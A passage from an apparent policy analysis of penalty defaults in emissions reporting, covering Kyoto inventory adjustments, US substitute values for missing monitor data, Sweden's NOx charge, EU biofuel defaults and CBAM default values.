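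This is what a successful penalty default would look like. The initial reports covered the base year and the assigned amount, where an adjustment was final and had the largest consequences, so governments had the strongest reason to revise their figures in time. But the 35 reports do not show how many Parties revised their estimates. Some may have had no serious problem, and others may have accepted an adjustment. The questions also covered matters other than emissions estimates, such as the registries that record each country's allowances. The figure excludes the inventories for 2008 to 2012, whose mandatory reviews only began in 2010.

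### Pulles's study of the revisions

Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, looked at whether the numbers in the inventories changed. Pulles, who had served as a lead reviewer, first asked about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff how long their work took. From the 46 replies, Pulles estimated that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year, of which secretariat staff worked roughly a quarter. An in-country review took about 150 working days, and one in Bonn took about 83.

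Pulles then compared successive estimates of the same year's emissions. Governments resubmit estimates for all past years with each inventory, so the submissions of 2010 to 2014 gave five estimates for 2008. Most changes between successive submissions were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and there seemed to be as many decreases as increases. The uncertainty in a country's total is generally between 3 and 8 percent, so most new estimates were within the uncertainty range of the old ones. Pulles concluded that the later estimates were not significantly different from the earlier ones, and compared the review process to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut".

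The even split between increases and decreases suggests that the threat of adjustment was not the main reason for revisions after 2010. Reviewers only list commitment-year problems that could lead to an underestimate of emissions, so if most revisions were attempts to avoid an adjustment, they should have raised emissions more often than they lowered them. The threat could still have caused some revisions, since governments also revise their figures when they get new statistics, and have their own reasons to correct overestimates.

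Pulles's results leave open the possibility that adjustments had an effect. The study leaves out submissions made before 2007, when the review process was still developing. By 2007, most countries had already set up their inventory systems and were submitting the reports that would determine their assigned amounts. If the prospect of a final base-year adjustment made governments improve their inventories, much of the improvement may have come too early to appear in the data. A revision that is small compared with the uncertainty can also be an improvement, for example when a government replaces a guess with a documented measurement.

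Pulles accepts that the reviews made inventories more complete and transparent, gave other countries more confidence in them and deterred cheating. These may be the main benefits of a default that governments can avoid by following the guidelines. But Pulles did not measure them separately, beyond noting that the reports accompanying the inventories had become longer.

The main analysis also excludes land use and forestry, where estimates changed so much that some countries reported net emissions in one submission and net removals in another. Because review teams had repeatedly accepted these figures, Pulles suspected that the IPCC's guidance was the problem. If reviewers cannot tell which of two very different estimates follows the guidelines, they have no clear basis for an adjustment.

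Pulles proposed that reviewers should ignore any issue that would change a total by less than a third or a half of its uncertainty range. This would save a lot of work, but governments would have little to fear from an adjustment for small sources.

### Other reasons to report well

Governments also had reasons other than the conservativeness factor to improve their inventories. The largest was probably access to emissions trading and the Protocol's other market mechanisms. The Compliance Committee's enforcement branch could suspend a Party's access until the Party resolved its reporting problems. UNFCCC's *Current review processes under the Convention* (2012) describes this as "a strong incentive for compliance with reporting requirements". It attributes the quality of inventories to the reviews, the long focus on inventories and the possible consequences of breaking the rules, and doesn't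 credit adjustments separately.

By October 2012, the enforcement branch had considered cases against eight Parties. In November 2009 it found Croatia ineligible to trade, and in June 2010 it suspended Bulgaria. Bulgaria regained eligibility in February 2011 and Croatia a year later. Ukraine, Romania and Lithuania regained theirs during 2012. For a country with allowances to sell, suspension could be much worse than an adjustment, because it stopped all sales instead of adding a few percent to the emissions estimate for one source.

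The two penalties are also connected, which makes their effects harder to separate. Adjustments counted in decisions about a Party's eligibility to trade, and reviewers had to record how much each one raised the Party's total and how often the same problem had occurred before. A government might therefore fix a small problem because it feared losing its trading rights, even if the adjustment itself would have been small.

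The reviews could also improve inventories without any penalty. Reviewers told governments what was wrong and how to fix it, and their reports were public, so a government that ignored them risked embarrassment. Many reviewers also worked on their own countries' inventories, and the UNFCCC secretariat thought the experience they gained from reviewing usually helped them improve those inventories.

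A shortage of reviewers probably weakened the threat of adjustment. The number of experts taking part fell from 165 in 2010 to 126 in 2011, and there were too few to cover the energy sector properly in the Bonn reviews. The UNFCCC secretariat had already warned in its 2010 report that the time needed to calculate adjustments might make deadlines hard to meet. In the reporting condition, these constraints lower *p*, the chance that a government with a faulty inventory will face the default.

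Countries without Kyoto targets could serve as a comparison group. The UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013) lists 44 Parties whose inventories experts reviewed that year, including the United States, which never joined the Protocol, and Turkey, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Cyprus and Malta, which had no targets in force. These countries went through much the same technical review, but reviewers could not adjust their figures. If their inventories improved as much as the others, that would be evidence that penalties are not important. Pulles's data include the United States, Turkey and Canada, which withdrew from the Protocol in 2012, but the study does not report whether their inventories changed differently from the others. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

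A comparison of inventory quality between countries with and without Kyoto targets would be hard to interpret. The group without targets is small and includes the United States, which had far more resources for its inventory than most Parties. Countries without targets also had no Kyoto trading rights to lose, so any difference could be due to trading rights rather than adjustments.

Comparing sources within the same inventories would better isolate the effect of the conservativeness factor. A country's reputation and trading rights depend on its whole inventory, but the factor ranges from 1.02 to 1.37 depending on the source. If the factor matters, governments should be quicker to fix problems that carry a high factor than problems of similar size that carry a low one. Researchers would have to account for uncertain sources usually being harder to measure. They would also need the Saturday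 Papers and the governments' replies, because problems that governments fixed in time never became adjustments.

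## Substitute values for missing power-plant readings in the United States and Sweden

Kyoto inventories consisted mostly of estimates, but large American power plants measure their emissions every hour. Coal-fired units must have a continuous emission monitoring system, which uses instruments in the chimney to record the concentration of each pollutant and the flow of gas. Under the Acid Rain Program, a federal trading scheme that began in 1995, the owner must hand over one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide the unit emits. When the instruments break down, the regulator needs a substitute figure for the missing hours.

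The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers missing readings in Part 75 of its air regulations. The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours (a year's worth) with valid readings. According to the section reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* (2023), the plant recalculates availability for every hour of a gap, so a monitor can fall into a harsher band before a long breakdown ends.

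Suppose a unit steadily emits sulphur dioxide at 400 parts per million (ppm), which comes to one ton an hour, and its monitor then fails for 20 hours. Over the last 720 hours of valid readings, the 90th percentile was 500 ppm, the 95th was 550 ppm and the highest reading was 700 ppm. The unit's maximum potential concentration, a ceiling that depends on the dirtiest fuel it might burn, is 2,000 ppm. The table applies the steps in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

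| Availability | Substitute for a short gap | Substitute for a longer gap | Charge for the 20-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 20 tons |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 27.5 tons |
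| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading | 35 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration | 100 tons |

At 96 percent monitor availability, the owner pays for the 20 tons the unit emitted, but at 75 percent it pays for 100 tons. If allowances cost $200 a ton, the same breakdown costs the owner with the worse record $16,000 more. The multiple here reaches five and depends on how well the owner has kept its monitor running, whereas the Kyoto conservativeness factor never exceeded 1.37 and depended on the type of source.

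The American rule starts as a best-estimate default and becomes a conservative one as the gaps add up. A unit that runs all year can lose 438 hours of data, or about 18 days, before availability drops below 95 percent, which allows for routine calibration and the occasional fault. The length of a gap also matters, because the higher value applies to every hour of a long gap. With 96 percent availability, the rule assigns the example unit 24 tons for a 24-hour gap and 31.25 tons for a 25-hour gap, which gives the operator a good reason to finish the repair within a day.

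Owners don't need a substitute value if a certified backup monitor was running, according to the eCFR. They can also use a lower substitute for a unit with a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas, if they show that the scrubber was working. When the monitor's availability is below 80 percent, the lower substitute is either the unit's maximum expected concentration or 1.25 times its highest recent reading with the scrubber on, whichever is higher. If that reading was 150 ppm and the expected maximum was below 150 ppm, the substitute would be about 188 ppm instead of 2,000 ppm.

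The rule for nitrogen oxides uses readings from the previous 2,160 hours, but only those taken when the unit was running at a similar load. Some owners can instead fill these gaps with an approved estimate based on other operating data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they lose this option when availability falls below 90 percent.

### Separating the substitute from the duty to monitor

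American plants must monitor their emissions however harsh the substitute values are. A low rate of missing readings could therefore be due to this legal duty, reliable instruments or fear of enforcement rather than the substitution rule. To isolate the rule's effect, a researcher would need to look at decisions that only the rule affects.

Researchers could use the steps to test whether owners respond to them. If owners do, gaps should end just before the 8-hour and 24-hour limits more often than repair times would explain, and more monitors should have availability just above 95, 90 and 80 percent than just below. EPA's *Revisions to the Definitions and the Continuous Emission Monitoring Provisions* (2002) changed the missing-data procedures, including how the limits were applied, so researchers could also compare behaviour before and after.

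The fall in the price of sulphur dioxide allowances, from more than $100 a ton in the early 2000s to less than $1 by 2012, offers another test. At $1 a ton, the worst substitute in the example adds only $80 to the cost of the breakdown. If owners kept their monitors running just as reliably after the price fell, the overcharge was probably not their main reason for doing so. The comparison would have to allow for better instruments and for other trading programmes that use the same readings.

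### Sweden's presumed emissions

Sweden is a better test of whether a harsh default can get parties to install monitors, because the law lets plants choose not to measure. Since 1992, Sweden has charged plants for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides emitted by their large boilers and other combustion units. The charge was SEK 40 per kilogram until 2008 and has been SEK 50 since. It first covered units that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful energy a year. Parliament lowered that minimum to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997.

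The state returns almost all the money to the plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce. A plant with average emissions per unit of energy gets back roughly what it paid, and cleaner plants get back more.

Section 5 of *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) lets operators pay the charge on their measured emissions if their equipment meets the required standard. Operators that do not measure pay as if they emitted 250 milligrams for every megajoule of energy in their fuel (mg/MJ). The law used to set a higher rate of 600 mg/MJ for gas turbines but now has a single rate.

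These rates were far above what most plants emitted. *Kväveoxidavgiften* (Svärdsjö and Gustafsson 2003), an evaluation for the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, cites an earlier study that put average emissions at about 100 mg/MJ in 1992 and 65 mg/MJ in 1995. The default was therefore two and a half times the average in 1992 and almost four times the average in 1995.

The rules are milder for operators whose monitor stops working. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulations on measuring equipment for determining environmental charge* (2017) let them estimate up to 37 missing hours a month from readings under comparable conditions. Beyond that, the Act lets them use one and a half times the emissions measured under comparable conditions for up to 1,440 hours (60 days) a year, after which the flat rate applies. For a boiler that normally emits 65 mg/MJ, the three values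 are 65, 97.5 and 250 mg/MJ.

### Which boilers gain from measuring

Svärdsjö and Gustafsson estimate that a monitoring system costs about SEK 100,000 a year to run at an average plant, and that the equipment costs SEK 250,000 to 300,000. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, report a higher estimate of SEK 140,000 to 193,000 per plant per year, based on a survey of 114 plants.

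The table uses the highest of these annual costs in the reporting condition. It assumes the original charge of SEK 40 and boilers that convert 90 percent of their fuel's energy into useful energy. The cut-off is the emission rate below which measuring is cheaper than paying the flat rate.

| Useful energy per year | Charge at the flat rate | Charge if measured at 100 mg/MJ | Net gain from measuring | Cut-off |
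|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GWh | SEK 2,000,000 | SEK 800,000 | SEK 1,007,000 | 226 mg/MJ |
| 25 GWh | SEK 1,000,000 | SEK 400,000 | SEK 407,000 | 202 mg/MJ |
| 5 GWh | SEK 200,000 | SEK 80,000 | −SEK 73,000 | 9 mg/MJ |

Measuring is worthwhile for a boiler at either size limit unless its emissions are more than about twice the 1992 average. For the smallest boiler, which the charge has never covered, the same default would act only as a tax. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner note that the scheme started with large plants because monitoring was expensive, and that falling costs helped the government extend it.

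The size of the charge matters as much as the cost of the monitor. At SEK 4 per kilogram, the cut-off for the 50 GWh boiler would also be 9 mg/MJ, and hardly anyone would measure. Svärdsjö and Gustafsson doubt that Sweden could have introduced a tax as high as SEK 40 without returning the money. They also cite a 2002 comparison by Sterner and Millock, which found that, of the schemes studied, only Sweden's had led to widespread use of advanced monitors. Sterner and Millock attributed this largely to the size of the charge.

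The table understates the gain from measuring because it treats emissions as fixed. An operator on the flat rate pays the same however cleanly its boiler burns, but one with a monitor can lower its charge by cutting emissions. Measuring may therefore save money even when a boiler's emissions start above the cut-off. Suppose the 50 GWh boiler emits 260 mg/MJ and could get down to 160 mg/MJ at a cost of SEK 20 per kilogram removed. The operator would spend SEK 400,000 on the reduction and up to SEK 193,000 on the monitor, but would pay SEK 720,000 less than the flat-rate charge.

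Operators did use their readings this way. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that about a third of the emission reductions from 1992 to 1996 cost little or nothing, because operators achieved them by fine-tuning combustion. They needed continuous readings to know which adjustments worked. In Karkkainen's terms, the default led firms to find out something nobody knew, which was useful to them as well as to the regulator.

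### How many plants installed monitors

Nearly all the boilers had monitors. Svärdsjö and Gustafsson followed 288 boilers that were in the scheme every year from 1997 to 2001. In 1997, five had no measurements and another eight used the flat rate for part of the year. In 2001, only three used the flat rate, and those three had no measurements. The share with monitors therefore rose from 98 to 99 percent.

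These figures start five years after the charge took effect and leave out boilers that entered or left the scheme. But 48 of the 288 boilers produced less than 40 GWh in 1997, the first year the charge covered units that small, and at least 43 of those 48 must have had a monitor that year. Some may have had one already, perhaps because they had produced more energy in earlier years, but this is still a very high share for a group with so little time to adjust.

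Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner call monitoring "mandatory". In practice it almost was, although an operator could avoid it by paying the flat rate.

Other rules may also have encouraged plants to measure. Many boilers have emission limits in their permits, and laws on large combustion plants and waste incinerators now require their own checks on monitors. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025), those laws apply to about a quarter of the operators that pay the charge. They cannot be the reason nearly all the others measure too, though permits might be part of it.

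It is harder to say how much of the effect came from setting the default so high. If the default had been 100 mg/MJ, the 1992 average, the owner of a 50 GWh boiler would have gained from measuring only if the boiler emitted less than 76 mg/MJ or could cheaply be brought below that level. Many owners would probably have stayed on the default at first. If the government had then reset the default to the average of the unmeasured boilers, as in Cicala and colleagues' model, more owners would have started measuring. The high default got almost every boiler measured without this gradual process, and the government did not need to know the average.

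The theory also predicts that the boilers without monitors will be the dirtiest. Svärdsjö and Gustafsson are inconsistent on this. They write that the flat rate is almost always unfavourable to the owner, but also that unmeasured boilers usually emit more than the flat rate. Both statements could be true if the first is about boilers in general and the second is about the few whose owners chose not to measure. The second may also be a mistake, and nobody can check it without measurements.

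### Automatic penalties and minor faults

In Sweden, the substitute value applies whenever readings are missing, without the exchanges that preceded a Kyoto adjustment, and the operator calculates the amount in its own annual declaration. In the early 2000s the agency needed only about five full-time staff for the whole scheme, and its costs were less than 0.7 percent of the charges. So *p*, the chance that a silent party will face the default, stays high at little cost.

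The Swedish rules also penalize operators who neglect their instruments. Operators must check them at least once a month, and if an instrument is too far off, all readings since the last successful check are invalid. A boiler that runs continuously and fails three monthly checks in a year loses about 2,160 hours of data. Of these, 37 hours a month fall within the allowance, 1,440 count at one and a half times the normal rate, and the remaining 600 or so count at the flat rate. An operator who checks every week would lose only a week's data for each failed check.

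Most plants now avoid the substitutes almost entirely. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the agency's report on the charge in 2024, attributes only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes of declared emissions to them. One unit that paid the flat rate all year had the highest declared emissions per unit of energy in the scheme.

The default can also make the data worse. In 2018 the Swedish agency rejected several companies' measurements, and the calculated emissions that replaced them raised the national total. Declared emissions per megawatt-hour were about 7 percent higher than in 2017 and 2019, so the 2018 figures show an increase in pollution that probably did not happen. If emissions per megawatt-hour had stayed at their 2017 level, the total would have been about 860 tonnes lower and the charges about SEK 43 million lower.

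The flat rate has become harsher because it has stayed at 250 mg/MJ while plants have become cleaner. In 2024 average emissions were 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour of useful energy, or about 44 mg/MJ for boilers that are 90 percent efficient. A 50 GWh boiler with average emissions would now pay about SEK 2 million more per year on the flat rate.

The flat rate is a severe penalty for a minor fault. In its 2025 impact assessment, the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency considered requiring operators to find out why each reading was missing. It rejected the idea because some causes are impossible to find, and an operator who failed might then have to pay the flat rate, which the agency called "disproportionate". It proposed instead that operators record the cause only if they can determine it.

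The agency can already overlook minor deficiencies. In 2024 it found that 19 plants, mostly ones on monthly checks, had not followed all the measuring rules, yet the substitute values totaled only 79 tonnes across the scheme. Either the faults affected few hours or the agency excused many of them. Some discretion is probably necessary when the default is so high, but operators who expect leniency have less reason to follow the rules.

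### Choosing when the monitor is off

The milder substitutes can be gamed because they assume that the missing hours were like the measured ones. Suppose the American unit has 96 percent availability and burns dirtier coal for 20 hours, which raises its emissions to 1,000 ppm, or 50 tons in total. If the monitor is out of service for exactly those hours, the substitute is the average of the hours before and after, which is still 400 ppm, so the owner pays for only 20 tons. The dirty hours also stay out of the readings used to fill later gaps.

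EPA's rules make it harder to switch off a scrubber and the emissions monitor together without detection. To use some of the milder substitute values, an owner with a scrubber or similar equipment must keep records showing that it was working while data were missing. Fuel and load records could help investigators find other deliberate monitor outages, since genuine breakdowns should not cluster in the hours when a unit burns its dirtiest coal.

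In Sweden, an operator whose instrument fails a check late in the month has a reason to adjust it and record a pass, because recording the failure would invalidate weeks of readings. An accredited laboratory must compare the operator's equipment with its own once a year, or every three years for units that run less than 2,000 hours a year. This should catch large errors, but the rules allow a consistent difference of up to 10 percent in the nitrogen oxide readings. An instrument that reads 8 percent low would pass and keep saving its owner money.

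Regulators could reduce the gain from well-timed gaps by using a high substitute value for even the shortest ones. If the American unit had to use the 90th percentile for all 20 hours, it would pay for 25 tons instead of 20, so hiding the dirty coal would save 25 tons instead of 30. But an honest owner would then overpay by 25 percent whenever a technician took the monitor offline to calibrate it, and would have a reason to calibrate it less often.

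## European default emission values for biofuels and imported goods

An instrument in a power plant's chimney can measure the plant's emissions, but the emissions from making a litre of biodiesel come from a fertilised field, a processing plant and the lorries and ships in between, often in several countries. The European Union (EU) therefore lets biofuel producers either use a published default value or calculate their own figure and have it checked. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods now have much the same choice.

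### Biofuels

Under the Renewable Energy Directive of 2009, a biofuel counted towards national targets only if its greenhouse gas emissions were at least 35 percent lower than those of the fossil fuel it replaced. The minimum saving for fuel from existing plants rose to 50 percent in 2018. Fuel from plants that opened after 5 October 2015 had to save at least 60 percent, and fuel from those opening from 2021 must save at least 65 percent.

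The directive listed a typical value and a default value for each common way of making a biofuel. The typical value was an estimate of representative emissions, and the default was the value a producer could claim without calculating its own. Processing emissions were about 40 percent higher in the default than in the typical value, but emissions from growing and transporting the crop were the same. The table gives the 2009 values for biodiesel, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel. The fossil fuel figure was 83.8 grams.

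| Biodiesel made from | Growing and transport | Processing (typical) | Processing (default) | Saving (typical) | Saving (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed | 30 | 16 | 22 | 45% | 38% |
| Soybeans | 32 | 18 | 26 | 40% | 31% |
| Palm oil, process not specified | 19 | 35 | 49 | 36% | 19% |
| Palm oil, mill captures methane | 19 | 13 | 18 | 62% | 56% |

Soybean and ordinary palm oil biodiesel met the 35 percent minimum on their typical values but not on their default values. Their producers needed better evidence to sell fuel that would count toward the European targets, and a palm oil mill could provide that evidence by showing that it captured the methane from its waste water. Rapeseed producers could rely on the default until the minimum rose to 50 percent.

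Producers could also use their own data for one stage and the default for another. Suppose a rapeseed producer's true emissions are 35 grams for growing, 10 for processing and 1 for transport, a saving of 45 percent. If it reports its own processing figure but uses the default of 29 grams for growing, it can declare a saving of 52 percent, enough to pass the later minimum. The directive limited this by allowing the growing default for European crops only in regions where average emissions were no higher than the default, but an individual farm could still emit more than its region's average.

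German figures suggest that producers respond more to a reward for each gram of emissions saved than to a minimum saving. Until 2014, German fuel suppliers had to sell a certain amount of biofuel, so a producer that could meet the minimum by declaring a 38 percent saving had little reason to prove that its actual saving was 55 percent. Since 2015, suppliers have had to cut the emissions of their fuel as a whole, which makes every extra gram saved valuable. According to Germany's Federal Office for Agriculture and Food, the average declared saving rose from roughly half in 2014 to about 70 percent in 2015 and more than 80 percent by 2018.

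Emissions from farming and processing do not fall that much in a year. Some producers probably replaced defaults with their own data, while suppliers bought more fuel made from waste and sent their lowest-emission consignments to Germany, where they were worth most. Lenient calculations could also have lowered the reported emissions.

Because the average was above 80 percent, most of the fuel cannot have been just above the legal minimum. There could still be a smaller cluster there, but only data on individual consignments would show it.

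The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2016 that the EU's system for certifying biofuels was not fully reliable. It criticised the Commission's supervision of the private certification schemes and found that the schemes did not properly check whether fuel sold as waste-based came from waste. This casts doubt on some of the high savings, but the auditors examined procedures and did not estimate how far producers' emissions figures were wrong.

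### Default values at the border

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European factories already have to hand over allowances for their emissions. Importers will have to hand over certificates for the emissions from making their goods abroad, starting with goods imported in January 2026. According to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026), certificate sales begin only on 1 February 2027, so nobody has paid the charge yet.

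An importer can declare the producing plant's actual emissions, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or use the EU's default for that product and country. The Commission explains its method in the law's recitals, or statement of reasons, which appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). The default starts from the average emissions of the producing country. If the data are too unreliable, the Commission is supposed to use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions.

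The Commission then adds a percentage mark-up to the default, which makes it less attractive than verified data. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* lists the mark-ups as 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. For fertilisers the mark-up is only 1 percent, which the Commission justifies in the recitals by unspecified "specific considerations".

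The Commission says it added these mark-ups because some plants emit more than their country's average, so a default without a mark-up would undercharge them. It had too little reliable data on individual foreign plants, so it looked instead at how far European plants differ from the European average. The CBAM default is therefore conservative by design. But the Commission did not set the percentages by working out what would persuade importers to verify their data, and the default works as a penalty default only if the mark-up is large enough.

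Figures that Cicala and colleagues collected on Brazilian steel give an idea of this. Blast furnaces emit about 2.07 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, emit about 0.46 tonnes and make 22 percent of the steel, so the average is 1.71 tonnes. The table assumes that the EU used this average as its default and that carbon costs €95 a tonne, a price the Commission has used in its estimates. It leaves out the cost of verification and the temporary deduction for the free allowances that European factories still receive.

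| Mark-up | Default (tonnes) | Gain from actual data, electric arc furnace | Gain from actual data, blast furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.88 | €135 per tonne of steel | −€18 |
| 20% | 2.06 | €152 | −€1 |
| 30% | 2.23 | €168 | €15 |

The operator of an electric furnace has a strong reason to report actual emissions under any of the three mark-ups. For the operator of an average blast furnace, reporting makes sense only from 2028, and only if verification costs less than €15 a tonne. The mark-up for fertilisers is 1 percent, so a producer with exactly average emissions would gain almost nothing by proving it.

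The default also has to cover precursors, the materials that went into a product. If a manufacturer cannot identify where a precursor came from, the default is the one for the country with the highest emissions for that precursor. Otherwise, a manufacturer that bought from a high-emission country could get a lower default by claiming not to know the origin.

In July 2026 the Commission corrected its default values. According to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), staff had made transcription mistakes while assembling the tables in a hurry. They left out some values for Albania, Gabon, Guatemala, Liberia, New Caledonia, Zambia and Zimbabwe, so importers of goods from those countries faced the general default for unlisted countries, which was the same or higher. Some of Taiwan's steel values were also wrong. The correction applies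 retroactively, and no importer had yet overpaid because certificate sales had not begun. To avoid rounding differences, the Commission also removed the columns showing values with the mark-up included, which the CBAM registry now calculates.

### How many importers used actual data

CBAM had a trial period from October 2023 to December 2025, in which importers reported emissions but paid nothing. They could use default values freely for the first three calendar quarters. After that, they were supposed to provide actual data or show that they had tried and failed to get it.

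The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) gives the share of imports with actual data in each quarter.

| Period | All imports | Consignments over 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 8–11% | 25–31% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 46–53% | 90–93% |

Sandbag (2024), a climate think tank in Brussels, reports that only 5 percent of importers chose actual data in the first reporting period. By the third quarter of 2025, 95 percent of importers bringing in more than 50 tonnes a year were reporting actual emissions.

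The sudden increase suggests that many importers could have obtained the data earlier but had no reason to ask for it. It is little evidence of the effect of mark-ups, however, because the trial defaults were global averages for each product and using them cost nothing. Importers changed their behaviour when the EU largely withdrew the defaults, which is closer to imposing a legal duty to report than to setting a harsh substitute figure.

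Some of the "actual" data also contained estimates. *What are the default values*, from the Vietnamese trade site WTO Center, explains that from July 2024 importers of complex goods could estimate up to 20 percent of total emissions, using defaults if they wished. It says they should still select "Actual data" on the form. No one had to verify the figures. The Commission thinks the number of outliers may have fallen by more than half, but this could be due to better measurement, fewer typing errors or suppliers learning which figures looked plausible. Some importers, for example, had confused kilograms with tonnes until the Commission changed the form.

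Few foreign producers had prepared to supply data directly. The EU had opened a portal in December 2024 where operators could upload a plant's emissions once and share them with all their European customers. A year later, the Commission counted only 78 registered operators.

The declarations for 2026 will test whether default values lead importers to report better data, because they are the first with a charge and a mark-up. Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026) gives September 2027 as the deadline for verifying the 2026 data.

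### The shortage of verifiers

Verification was hardly available for much of 2026. The Commission published guidance for foreign plants on 14 August and guidance for verifiers ten days later, according to its list of *CBAM legislation and guidance*. Verifiers could get access to the CBAM registry only from 1 September (The Brussels Times, *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*, 2026).

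Even large certification firms were accredited late. Germany's accreditation body approved TÜV SÜD on 18 November. A week later CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, announced that it had Dutch accreditation (Haas 2026, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*). Shanghai Metals Market had warned in July of a verification bottleneck for Asian exporters of stainless steel, in *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*.

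The Commission expected this and gave the shortage of verifiers as one reason for phasing in the mark-up. It wanted importers to be able to use defaults in the early years and "rely on actual emissions subsequently". A low mark-up is sensible while firms cannot get their data checked, because a high one would only increase the charge. InterTradeIreland's *default values vs verified values* describes importers budgeting on the default as a worst case until verified data became available.

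Verifiers can check a plant's 2026 data in 2027 if the plant kept fuel and production records from January 2026. But a plant that waited for the August guidance before measuring anything may have a gap for most of the year that a verifier cannot fill.

The supply of verifiers should grow. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a Sandbag report for Chinese firms, explains that verifiers already accredited for the EU's own carbon market have a fast track to approval and can entrust work to Chinese organisations. The Commission has also made it easier to replace site visits with virtual ones. Virtual visits lower the cost of reporting but may make false reports harder to detect.

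### Exporters' objections

For small exporters, verification may cost more than it saves, even when verifiers are easy to find. Neder estimates that for flat steel the default may be cheaper than actual data for anyone exporting less than 550 tonnes a year to the EU in 2026, and less than 350 tonnes in 2034. The cost of a site visit hardly depends on how much steel the plant sends to Europe, but the overcharge from using the default rises with every tonne. The EU avoids many such cases by exempting importers of up to 50 tonnes a year, who make up about 90 percent of all importers but whose goods account for about 1 percent of the emissions.

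Confidentiality is another obstacle. Sandbag notes that some exporting countries may not want their factories to share information about processes and materials with outsiders. Neder says importers may demand detailed emissions reports from suppliers to protect themselves, even though the EU does not require importers to collect them. A supplier can avoid handing over these reports by covering the importer's risk with a cash deposit or bank guarantee. In the extended reporting condition, confidentiality concerns are part of *k*, the cost of letting others learn the figure, and the supplier puts up the deposit or guarantee to keep *k* low.

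At UN climate conferences, developing countries have objected to the CBAM charge itself, complaining that it neither exempts their products nor treats them more favourably. The Commission expects it to reduce the poorest countries' combined output by less than 0.01 percent by 2035. But a small exporter with no verifier nearby could still lose its European customers.

Electricity is the clearest case of a default that is hard to avoid. The default assumes that imported power comes from fossil fuels, even when it comes from Albania, which generates its electricity from water and sun. Importers may declare actual emissions instead, but only if they meet conditions on purchase contracts and grid capacity that many consider impossible. In its *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission accepted that the default may overstate emissions and that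 the conditions had proved very difficult to meet, and proposed changes to both. Until those changes take effect, the rule taxes clean electricity and yields little information about it.

### Clean goods report, dirty goods stay on the default

Importers can choose product by product whether to use actual data or defaults, so they can use actual data for clean goods and defaults for dirty ones. Sandbag warned in 2024 that this would lead to under-reporting overall, even if every declaration was correct. A mark-up on the defaults reduces under-reporting but eliminates it only if the default is above the emissions of the dirtiest plant.

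Exporters can also choose which goods to send. A steel company might supply Europe from its cleanest mill and other markets from the rest, or put more scrap into the steel it sells to Europe. The declared emissions would be accurate, but total emissions would not change. The Commission has partly limited this by requiring a plant that makes the same product in several ways to declare the average emissions, but a company can still choose which plant supplies Europe.

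Neder estimates that the annual charge on China's exports, once CBAM is fully in force in 2034, would be €1,385 million if those exports had average emissions, but €303 million if exporters reserved their lowest-carbon products for Europe. They could easily do this for flat steel, because the goods covered by CBAM account for only 0.8 percent of Chinese production.

Buyers may already be distinguishing between clean and dirty producers. The Commission cites a study in which Indian steel exporters with emissions near or below the European average raised their prices by 2 to 3 percent, while high-emission exporters' prices fell by about 9 percent. These changes came before any charge applied, so a clean firm may gain more from reporting than the reporting condition implies.

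Country defaults also create an incentive to route production through a country with a low default value. EY (2025) describes proposed rules against artificially redesigning supply chains in this way and against misdeclaring emissions.

Sandbag proposes using defaults for nearly everything. If importers couldn't report their own data, there would be no selection, and the defaults could be close to the national average instead of deliberately high. Importers would also save the cost of verification. Sandbag argues that governments would then have a reason to clean up whole industries. But a single mill that cut its emissions would barely change the national average, so it would get almost no reward.

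### Five mills and a moving default

Cicala and colleagues' moving default, which follows the average of the silent firms, deals with selection without taking away the choice.

Suppose a country has five steel mills of equal size, emitting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tonnes per tonne of steel, and that verification costs each mill as much as the charge on 0.6 tonnes. The default starts at 3 tonnes, the average of all five. The two cleanest mills verify, because they save the charge on 2 tonnes and 1 tonne. The default then rises to 4, the average of the other three, so the 3-tonne mill verifies too. This raises the default to 4.5, the average of the last two. The 4-tonne mill would save the charge on only 0.5 tonnes by verifying, so the process stops with three mills verified.

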